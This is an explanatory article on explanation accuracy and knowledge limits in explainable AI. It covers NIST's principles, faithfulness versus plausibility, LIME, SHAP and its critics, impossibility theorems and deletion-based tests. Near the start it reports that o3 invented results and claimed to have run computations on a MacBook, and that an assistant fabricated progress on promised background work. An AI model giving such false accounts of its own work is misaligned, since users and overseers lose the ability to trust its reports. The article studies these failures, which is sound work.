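# Explanation accuracy and knowledge limits in explainable AI

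## What explanation accuracy and knowledge limits mean

Explainable AI is the part of artificial intelligence research that aims to give people reasons for what an AI system does. Explanation accuracy is how correctly those reasons describe why the system produced an output or how it works. A system's knowledge limits are the points beyond which it was not designed to work or its answers are unreliable. Both are questions of whether a system's statements about itself are true, because "I am not sure" and "I refused the loan because of your debts" are both claims about the system.

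In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 gave a clear example of this kind of false statement. The nonprofit research company Transluce found that when users questioned outputs o3 had made up, it justified them, and even claimed to have run computations on an external MacBook Pro and copied the results into ChatGPT, as Futurism reported. o3 is a language model, a program that its developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time, and further training makes it useful for answering questions. It runs in data centres and has no laptop. The MacBook story is easy to follow, but it has nothing to do with how o3 arrived at its output. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a related failure in which an assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, named delivery times it had no way to meet, and fabricated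 progress.

### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that specialises in measurement, has a framework that helps to pin down what went wrong there. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it after a public workshop and a public comment period. They propose four principles for any AI system that is supposed to be explainable:

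- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people who are to receive the explanation can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process, or both.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

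The Explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a false explanation satisfies it. A false explanation in simple words also satisfies the Meaningful principle. The MacBook story satisfies both principles but fails on explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to be true.

Under the definition of explanation accuracy, an explanation can make a claim about a system's output or about its process. Phillips and colleagues use "output" to mean a particular result or action, such as approving or refusing a loan. They use "process" to mean the design and workflow behind all the results, including the data used to build the system. "We refused you because your debts are too high" is a claim about an output, while "We built the model from ten years of repayment records" is a claim about the process. The claim about the process can be true even if the reason given to the applicant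 is false.

### Right answers, accurate reasons and convincing reasons

Two other properties are easy to mistake for explanation accuracy. Decision accuracy is whether the system's answer is right, regardless of its explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, the usual research term for explanation accuracy.

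*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper (2020), distinguishes all three with a fictional example. A program labels film reviews as positive or negative and highlights the words that supposedly determined the label. It wrongly labels this review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The cause was the word "Iran", which the program had come to associate with bad reviews. Replacing it with "Hawaii" changes the label to positive. But the program highlights "disappointed", so a reader would think it had made an innocent mistake about a negative word, when it was actually biased against Iran.

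Varying the word that did the work and the word that the program highlights gives the other combinations:

| Word the label turned on | Highlight | Accurate? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | disappointed | no | yes |
| Iran | Iran | yes | no |
| Iran | a comma | no | no |
| disappointed | disappointed | yes | yes |

The label is wrong in every row. If the program instead read a hostile review containing the same two words, from someone bored and disappointed by a documentary about Iran, "negative" would be the correct label and nothing else in the table would change. So we can't tell from a correct label whether the reason given for it is the real one.

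The top row is the most worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that situation.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being accurate, as another invented case from the same paper shows. A system marks the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer, but it marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system, because sensible-looking marks go with right answers and odd-looking ones with wrong answers. Yet every explanation is false, since the marked words had nothing to do with the answer. For the same reason, Jacovi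 and Goldberg rule out asking people to judge accuracy by eye. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and people's ratings measure plausibility instead.

### How much an explanation may leave out

An explanation is nearly always simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information, and on some inputs it will differ from the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strictly labeling methods faithful or unfaithful is of little use, because a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. They propose judging accuracy by degree instead. A method might be accurate enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of inputs but not another. Researchers have several competing formal measures of that degree.

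A brief explanation can still be accurate. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the first two words explain the last two. The alert leaves out why the forecasters issued the warning, so it would score poorly by some measures. What it does say is correct, and adding radar readings would only slow down people who need to take shelter. An engineer debugging the warning system, however, needs those readings. Similarly, a neuroscientist can describe the same finding accurately but differently to a colleague, a student and her parents.

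There is a limit, however, to what an explanation can leave out. Phillips and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller, who says a faithful explanation conveys a true understanding "without hiding important details". A reasonable reading is that a short explanation is accurate at its own level of detail if what it states is correct and the missing detail would not overturn the reader's conclusion. For example, "Refused because of low income" is an accurate explanation of a loan decision if income was the main ground and a dozen other factors made small differences, but not if the same applicant would have got the loan with another postcode.

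An explanation can also accurately report what one part of a system received and still give the reader a false account of why the whole system reached its answer. In the fictional film-review program, a selector picks out words, and a predictor receives only those words and produces the label. Many researchers would call the program's highlight faithful by construction, because "disappointed" was all the predictor received. But the selector had already classified the review as "negative" because of "Iran", and then passed along a word that would lead the predictor to the same label.

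Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of this kind of hidden communication in real two-part systems. They trained a separate network to guess a system's label from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a set of film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the network correctly guessed 69% of one system's labels and 54% of another's. As they point out, this shows only that nothing in the design stops the predictors from using the pattern of highlights as a code, not that the predictors did so. They propose that an explanation should give a true account of what caused the decision, and that the system's behaviour should also match what a person would naturally take the explanation to mean.

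### The forms an explanation takes

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the model itself. The standard example is a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Researchers disagree about whether readable models make less accurate decisions. Phillips and colleagues cite several who say they do, and Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases they don't and that high-stakes decisions should rest on them wherever possible. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested like any other. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language-processing network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

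When a model is too complex to understand by inspection, a separate method is needed to explain its outputs. Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as an entry on a loan form, a word or a patch of an image, a number for its share in the output. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these numbers using game theory. It treats the features as players on a team and the model's output as the team's payoff, and credits each player with the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join.

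Suppose a credit model gives a typical applicant 50 points. Substituting one applicant's income raises the score to 60, substituting only her savings leaves it at 50, and substituting both raises it to 80. If her income is substituted first, it adds 10 points and her savings then add 20. If her savings are substituted first, they add nothing and her income then adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, income adds 20 points and savings add 10, which together account for the 30 points she gained. The arithmetic is exact, but someone who sees only the averages cannot tell that her savings added nothing to the score without her income.

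A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one and serves as an explanation of it. It may imitate the complex model's behaviour on all inputs or only on inputs similar to the one being explained. LIME, another common method, does the latter. It runs many altered copies of an input through the complex model (for a photograph, copies with random patches blacked out), fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model to give each feature a number. LIME therefore also produces a feature attribution.

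The natural test of a surrogate is its fidelity, which is how often or how closely it reproduces the original model's outputs. But high fidelity is not the same as explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues cite Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani's observation that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead users. For example, if a lender's model relies on ethnicity, and postcode closely tracks ethnicity in the area, a surrogate that mentions only postcode could match nearly every decision while hiding the model's reliance on ethnicity.

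A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, used to show what the model would have done with it. For example, a loan applicant would have been approved with £3,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running the changed application. The explanation need not reveal anything about the model's inner workings, which suits companies that want to keep them secret. But many different changes would usually have reversed the decision, and an applicant typically hears about only one.

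Language models also produce explanations in ordinary prose. A self-explanation, such as the MacBook story, is the model's own account of why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models, which routinely produce such text, as models that show their working. A model can use its chain of thought to produce the answer, whereas an account written afterwards cannot have influenced that answer.

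Neither form is guaranteed to be accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in 2020 that training a text generator on examples of human explanations rewards text that resembles what a person would write, but nothing in that training ties the text to the model's computation. People run code on MacBooks and mention it in writing, which may be why o3 claimed to have used one.

All these forms can be tested for simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Researchers do not quite agree on what this tests. Phillips and colleagues treat it as part of whether an explanation is meaningful to people, while Jacovi and Goldberg discuss it as a way to measure fidelity when the explanation is not itself a predictive model.

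### Two ways past a system's limits

NIST illustrates knowledge limits with a program that identifies bird species from photographs. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the input is outside the program's domain, and the program should respond that it found no bird and so cannot name a species. If a user submits a picture of a bird that is too blurred to identify, the input is within the domain, but the program's confidence in its most likely answer falls below an internal threshold. The program should then respond that it found a bird but the image quality is too low to identify the species.

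A confidence threshold may not reject the apple, because a program that can only divide its confidence among bird species may well assign most of it to a red one, such as the cardinal. Even for the blurred bird, the threshold helps only if the program is less confident when it is wrong, a property researchers call calibration.

Phillips and colleagues word this principle in two ways, and the difference matters to users. Their short definition requires the system to operate only within its limits, so a program that returned a blank screen for the apple would comply. Their longer discussion says the system should also identify and declare the cases beyond its limits. That declaration is an explanation, and like any other it can be inaccurate. If the photograph is sharp but the species was missing from the training data, a program that reports a poor photograph is right to abstain, or decline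 to answer, but gives a false reason.

### How well people explain themselves

Doctors and judges also have to give reasons for their decisions, so Phillips and colleagues asked how well people would meet the same principles. People do badly on explanation accuracy because the reasons they readily offer do not reliably match the mental process behind the decision. For example, people are wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone. Psychologists call this misplaced trust in insight into one's own mind the introspection illusion.

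Choice blindness is the most striking evidence. In the original experiment, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, participants saw 15 pairs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair, and then explained the choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had turned down. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and that some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had. Later researchers found the effect in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of certainty, specificity,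 emotionality and other verbal markers found no significant difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) casts doubt on whether those participants were really blind to the swap. In the study, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. They reported 56.4% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards the experimenters revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, which raised the total detected to 92.1%. Guessing cannot explain this, since participants wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention at the time. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but all ten said later that they had noticed, and nine of them had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

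The result does not show that people in the 2005 experiment noticed as often, because these participants had five seconds to look at each picture, more swaps to notice and no conjuror to contend with. It still weakens the case that people lack access to their own choices. It does less to show that their explanations are accurate, because eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they had not chosen. Those made-up reasons were inaccurate whether or not the participants knew it.

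People are somewhat better at recognising when they may be wrong. Most misjudge their ability relative to others, which is the Dunning-Kruger effect, and experts are also poor at predicting their own accuracy. But in a study of face perception, people's estimates did change with the difficulty of the task, and when people rate their confidence in a particular decision, their ratings predict accuracy better than chance. An eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if interrogation has not contaminated the memory and not too much time has passed. Phillips and colleagues had no comparable evidence on machines. Their 2021 review lists several methods for testing explanation accuracy, but it omits knowledge limits because they knew of so little work on developing and evaluating them in AI systems.

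## Mathematical results on what a simplified explanation can tell us

LIME and SHAP reduce a complex model to a short list of numbers. Because each method has an exact definition, researchers don't need to test any particular system to prove what we can and cannot learn about the model from such a list.

### How LIME fits its surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set LIME up as an optimisation problem. LIME describes the input in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches of a photograph are visible. Its surrogate is the simple model that best matches the complex model's outputs on altered copies, which have random words or patches missing:

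ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, x is the input, and G is a family of simple models. In practice these are linear models, which give each word or patch a weight and add up the weights. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it zero for an explanation of up to K words and infinite for a longer one, so K is a hard limit on length. L measures how poorly g matches f around x:

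L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words or patches each copy kept. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so a mismatch on a close copy adds more to the sum. The user chooses σ, which sets how far a copy can be from the original and still carry much weight.

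A simplified explanation can be very useful for finding flaws that a program's accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one classification gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the program had learned a quirk of the data set.

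The method's inventors acknowledge two limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will match it there. Users can detect the second problem from LIME's report of how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to random variation in those copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

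### Why matching outputs is not enough

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogate explanations must be wrong somewhere. If a simple surrogate computed exactly what the original model computes, the two would be equivalent, and people could use the surrogate and discard the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust the explanations or the model behind them.

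That conclusion doesn't quite hold for someone with access to the model. An engineer can run the surrogate and the original on the same case and discard the explanation if their outputs differ, which a defendant or loan applicant usually can't do. But even for the engineer, matching outputs don't show that the explanation is correct, because the two models may reach them for different reasons.

Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again after release. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data sets Rudin worked with, so a surrogate that used race could reproduce many of the predictions. Its explanation for a prediction would then be "because they are black", even though the original model never received anyone's race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary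 risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that a surrogate cannot show whether COMPAS depends on race, but doesn't claim to know that it does not.

A surrogate can match a model on every real case and still rely on different information. Suppose that in a lender's records, the people who own homes are exactly the people who have savings. A model that uses only home ownership and a surrogate that uses only savings will then agree on every record. Telling them apart requires testing both on a case outside the records, such as an applicant with a home but no savings.

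In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and they checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. If two features carry nearly the same information, training a model twice can produce one good model that relies mainly on the first feature and an equally good one that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, so it can't be stable across both. Only declaring a tie avoids this conflict, and that makes the ranking incomplete.

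Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of them. Income and debt-to-income ratio are a typical pair, which matters to lenders who take the reasons in their refusal notices from SHAP. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The averages give a stable description of what the training data support, but they do not explain the one model that scored a particular applicant.

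Medical data show a similar pattern. *Signal or noise?* compares networks trained to classify electrocardiograms, with only the random seed changed between them. All the networks performed well, yet the correlation between their feature attributions averaged only 0.52. Some of that disagreement may come from the attribution methods rather than from real differences between the networks.

### Where Shapley values come from

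SHAP takes its numbers from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. Let v(S) be what a set S of players would win without the others. With n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the proportion of all n! joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, since they can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So the formula is the average over joining orders from the credit-score example earlier, written out in full.

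The main mathematical argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the method in 2017. As *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates it, the theorem covers explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up. Among these, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers plus a starting value must equal the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes the same or more, its number must not go down.

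The theorem doesn't specify v. A loan model can't run on an application with no income entry, so defining v requires a way to handle features that are not in S. One option is a fixed baseline, such as a typical applicant's value. The standard definition of SHAP instead uses the model's average output over all inputs with the same values for the features in S. Each choice gives different Shapley values for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that attributions have meaning only relative to such choices, and they want researchers to report the choices they make.

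Users also need to know whether an importance score describes the model or the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME and several other methods assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. For example, a fever detector might subtract the room temperature from a skin reading. Room temperature has nothing to do with illness, but the detector uses it, so a non-zero importance score describes the detector accurately but misleads a doctor looking for symptoms.

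### Two different rules with the same Shapley values

One lender approves anyone who has a steady income or a guarantor, and another requires both. A steady income is represented by x₁ = 1, a guarantor by x₂ = 1, and approval by an output of 1. The applicant has both, so her input is (1,1), and the baseline is someone with neither, (0,0).

| Features set to the applicant's values | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
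|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| income only | 1 | 0 |
| guarantor only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can join in two orders, each with weight ½. Under the OR rule, income adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Under the AND rule, it adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. By symmetry, the guarantor's value is also ½ under both rules.

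The two applicants therefore get identical explanations, but if the guarantor drops out, only the second applicant loses her loan. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but neither applicant can tell from them whether she would keep her loan without the guarantor, which is the question she is most likely to ask.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024) that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. This differs from the complete rankings that Caraker and colleagues discuss. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model.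 SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input puts little constraint on its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the question must concern how the model behaves close to the input, while the baseline includes inputs outside that neighbourhood.

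Suppose someone uses a rule based on attributions to judge whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The rule has one rate of correct answers when the truth is "raise" and another when it is "lower". A coin toss gives two rates that add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

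A model whose only feature is income shows why. Suppose the score is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.7 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.5. But the score might still be rising at her income, or it might have peaked at a lower income and now be falling. Both curves pass through the same two points, so both get the same attribution. Linearity helps extend the construction to models with many features, because the attributions of a model's separate pieces add up.

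This is a worst-case result, and SHAP's numbers are fully informative for some simple classes of models. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the baseline, so anyone who knows that difference can calculate the exact effect of changing the feature. But people mostly use SHAP on models too complex for such guarantees.

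The gradient, the slope of the model's output at the input, correctly gives the effect of a very small change. LIME can also distinguish the two lenders' rules if σ is small enough. With a constant term in its linear model, it then gives each feature a weight near 0 under OR and near 1 under AND, which correctly describes the effect of removing one feature. But these weights don't satisfy completeness, because they add up to about 0 under OR and 2 under AND, while the output rose by 1. With a very large σ, LIME again gives every feature a weight of ½ under both rules.

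The simplest method is to query the model directly. Running each lender's rule once without the guarantor shows what the decision would be in that case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which they found can outperform far more elaborate attribution methods. Tests that grade an explanation by altering the input use the same idea. The number of queries needed grows quickly if the question is about many features changing together.

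### The dispute over SHAP

In *Explainability is Not a Game*, João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang (2024) argue that SHAP can give a score of zero to the only feature that matters for a prediction. Their example is a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For honours students, the prediction is always 1. For other students, it is 0 unless they study arts, in which case it is 4 for those from non-urban households and 7 for those from urban ones.

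For example, an honours student from an urban household who studies science gets a prediction of 1, and her honours status alone guarantees it. Yet her SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, about 0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for studying science. Honours status scores 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Across all possible students, the average prediction is 17/12, and learning that a student has honours lowers it to 1. But among science students the average is ½, and learning that a student has honours raises it to 1. Weighted by Shapley's formula, the four contributions of honours status are −5/36, −4/36, 3/36 and 6/36, which sum to zero.

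The scores depend on students quite unlike her. If the model predicted 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7 for arts students without honours, honours status would become her most important feature, even though the predictions for honours students would not have changed.

Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no minimal set of features that guarantees that prediction. They checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features, and in more than 99% of them, SHAP gave at least one irrelevant feature a non-zero score. The total reversal in the college example, a more severe failure, never occurred among these functions, so it needs a slightly more complex model.

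One could reply that SHAP and relevance measure different things, since SHAP divides up the gap between this prediction and the average one, while relevance concerns what would keep the prediction fixed. The critics anticipated this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), arguing that SHAP also disagrees with adversarial examples, the smallest changes to an input that change the output. For the science student, that change is losing her honours status. This is weaker support than it seems, because the critics' own work shows that adversarial examples are closely connected to their notion of relevance. But it does clarify their practical complaint that a reader who sees a zero will assume the feature made no difference, which is false in this case.

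Another reply was that the examples were artificial classifiers with only a few possible outputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the same failure occurs in models where a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. Defenders also point to SHAP's record. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote two researchers who cite its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in published discoveries, and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. Both sides have a point, since a method can suggest good hypotheses for scientists to test and still be a poor basis for telling someone why she was refused a loan.

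The critics have since narrowed their claim. In 2023 they called Shapley values inadequate in general. In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) instead attributed the problem to the choice of v. They let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The science student's honours status then gets a Shapley value of 1 and her other features get 0. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) explicitly rejects the conclusion that explainable AI should abandon Shapley values.

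Létoffé and colleagues' software for the new scores, nuSHAP, often ranks features very differently from SHAP. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the top-ranked features, the average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small data set about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises. The comparison also can't establish which ranking is better, because that depends on whose definition of importance one accepts. The correction does not help with the two lenders, because the new scores are still ½ and ½ under both rules.

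### Explanations with a guarantee

One way to explain a model's output is to give a minimal set of features whose values guarantee that output, called an abductive explanation. For a model that computes a function f, a set of features X is sufficient for an input v if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on the features in X. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee.

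Abductive explanations distinguish the two lenders. Under the OR rule, the applicant has two, "steady income" and "guarantor", and either is enough. Under the AND rule, she has one, "steady income and guarantor". Averaging had given each factor one half under both rules.

A program can find such an explanation by starting with all the features and trying to release them one at a time. At each step, a verifier searches for either a proof that the output cannot now change or a counterexample. If it finds a proof, the feature stays released. This takes only one check per feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values, by comparison, require an average over every subset of features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets.

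But each check can be extremely hard, because the verifier has to rule out a counterexample among all possible inputs. Finding the smallest sufficient set is even harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. The proof applies even to additive models, which sum the outputs of small networks that each take only a few features as input.

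Recent work has brought the cost down in several ways:

- *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts from a much smaller version of the network and refines it only as far as necessary. A user who stops early still gets a set that guarantees the output, though perhaps one with more features than it needs.
- *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) exploits networks that treat each feature separately, so that the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.
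- *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks. Networks with tens of millions of parameters still take about an hour per image, even when their developers have trained them to be easy to verify.

Even these networks are far smaller than today's leading language models. In a 2024 course, Marques-Silva gave "No!" as the most likely answer to the standard question of whether logic-based methods work on a given highly complex model.

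The guarantee also covers only the program's inputs and outputs. If two programs give the same output on every input, they have the same abductive explanations, even if one looks the answers up in a table and the other calculates them. This limit matters to an engineer who wants to know how the program works, but not to an applicant who wants to know what would preserve her loan.

### Using models that people can read

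Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by replacing the complex model with a readable one, such as a short list of rules. The list is an accurate explanation because it is what the computer runs. Rudin's argument that readable models need not make worse decisions is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. A three-rule model that used only age and past crimes predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, most COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error.

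Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed faults in the data that could then be fixed. Rudin thinks the main obstacle to readable models is commercial, since a company can hardly charge per use for three rules that anyone can write on a card.

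Readable models have problems too. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a linear model in which thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is visible. Correlated features also cause problems for readable models. Lasso, a popular way to fit linear models with few features, may keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other, and a retrained model may do the reverse. Each model's weights accurately describe how it makes predictions, but they don't show which feature matters in the world.

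A small decision tree can also mislead someone who reads it correctly. Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev state this objection in the title of their paper *No silver bullet: interpretable ML models must be explained*, listed in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024). Suppose the OR lender's tree checks income first, and checks for a guarantor only if the applicant has no steady income. An applicant with a guarantor and no steady income follows the path "no steady income, has a guarantor, approve". Read as a reason, the path suggests that her lack of income helped. But the guarantor alone was enough, so the abductive explanation leaves income out.

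Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful data. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. On open-ended language tasks, no model simple enough to read in full performs nearly as well as large networks. People who use those networks have to rely on explanations that could be wrong, so they need a way to test them.

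## Experiments that change the input and measure the output

The most common way to test an explanation of a complex model is to use it to choose a change to the input, then measure the effect on the output. For example, if the explanation marks a word as important, an experimenter can delete the word, run the model again and see whether its score changes. Researchers have built many measures on this idea, and the measures often rank the same explanations in different orders.

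A small example shows how this happens. A model has three input features, A, B and C. With all three present, it gives its answer a score of 0.9. With some of them missing, it gives that same answer a lower score:

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| C only | 0.2 |
| none | 0.1 |

### Deleting the highlight, or keeping nothing else

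DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that highlight part of a text. Let f(x) be the model's score for its original answer and R the set of highlighted features. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the score drops sharply when the highlighted features are removed. A low sufficiency value is better, despite the name, because it means the highlighted features alone are enough to keep the score high.

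Suppose an explanation of the three-feature model may name only one feature. C is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because deleting C lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4, while deleting A lowers it by only 0.1. But A is better by sufficiency, because keeping only A leaves a score of 0.45, a loss of 0.45, while keeping only C leaves 0.2, a loss of 0.7.

Both results are correct. C is useful mainly in combination with other features, so the model performs much worse without it but also performs poorly with C alone. A is fairly useful alone, but removing it has little effect because B and C together can almost replace it.

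Reporting only one of these measures is risky, as the two lenders from the previous section show. One requires a steady income or a guarantor (the OR rule), and the other requires both (the AND rule). If the explanation for the applicant who has both is "steady income", its comprehensiveness under the OR rule is 0, the worst value, because the guarantor alone would still secure the loan. Its sufficiency is also 0, which is the best value. Under the AND rule, both measures equal 1, the best value for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency. Together, the measures distinguish two rules that have the same Shapley values. With comprehensiveness alone, a true explanation would get the worst score under the OR rule, where her income was enough to secure the loan.

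Feature attributions give each feature a score instead of highlighting a selection, so an experimenter must decide how many of the top features to delete. DeYoung and colleagues either selected as many words as people had highlighted on average in the same data set, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also scored random attributions as a baseline.

On film reviews, LIME averaged 0.187 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random numbers. Attention weights came closest to the words that people had marked as evidence, even though deleting the words attention ranked highest affected the model less than deleting those chosen by LIME or gradients. On a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, attention did worse than random on sufficiency, with a loss of 0.583 against 0.487. These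 results illustrate the difference between plausibility and explanation accuracy, though the models were small by today's standards.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoided choosing a cut-off by removing an image's pixels gradually. Their deletion measure starts with the whole image, removes pixels from the most to the least important, and plots the model's score against the share removed. Their insertion measure starts with a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Each measure is the area under its curve:

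deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x without its top share t) dt

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(only the top share t of x) dt

A good explanation makes the score fall early under deletion and rise early under insertion, so the area under the deletion curve is small and the area under the insertion curve is large.

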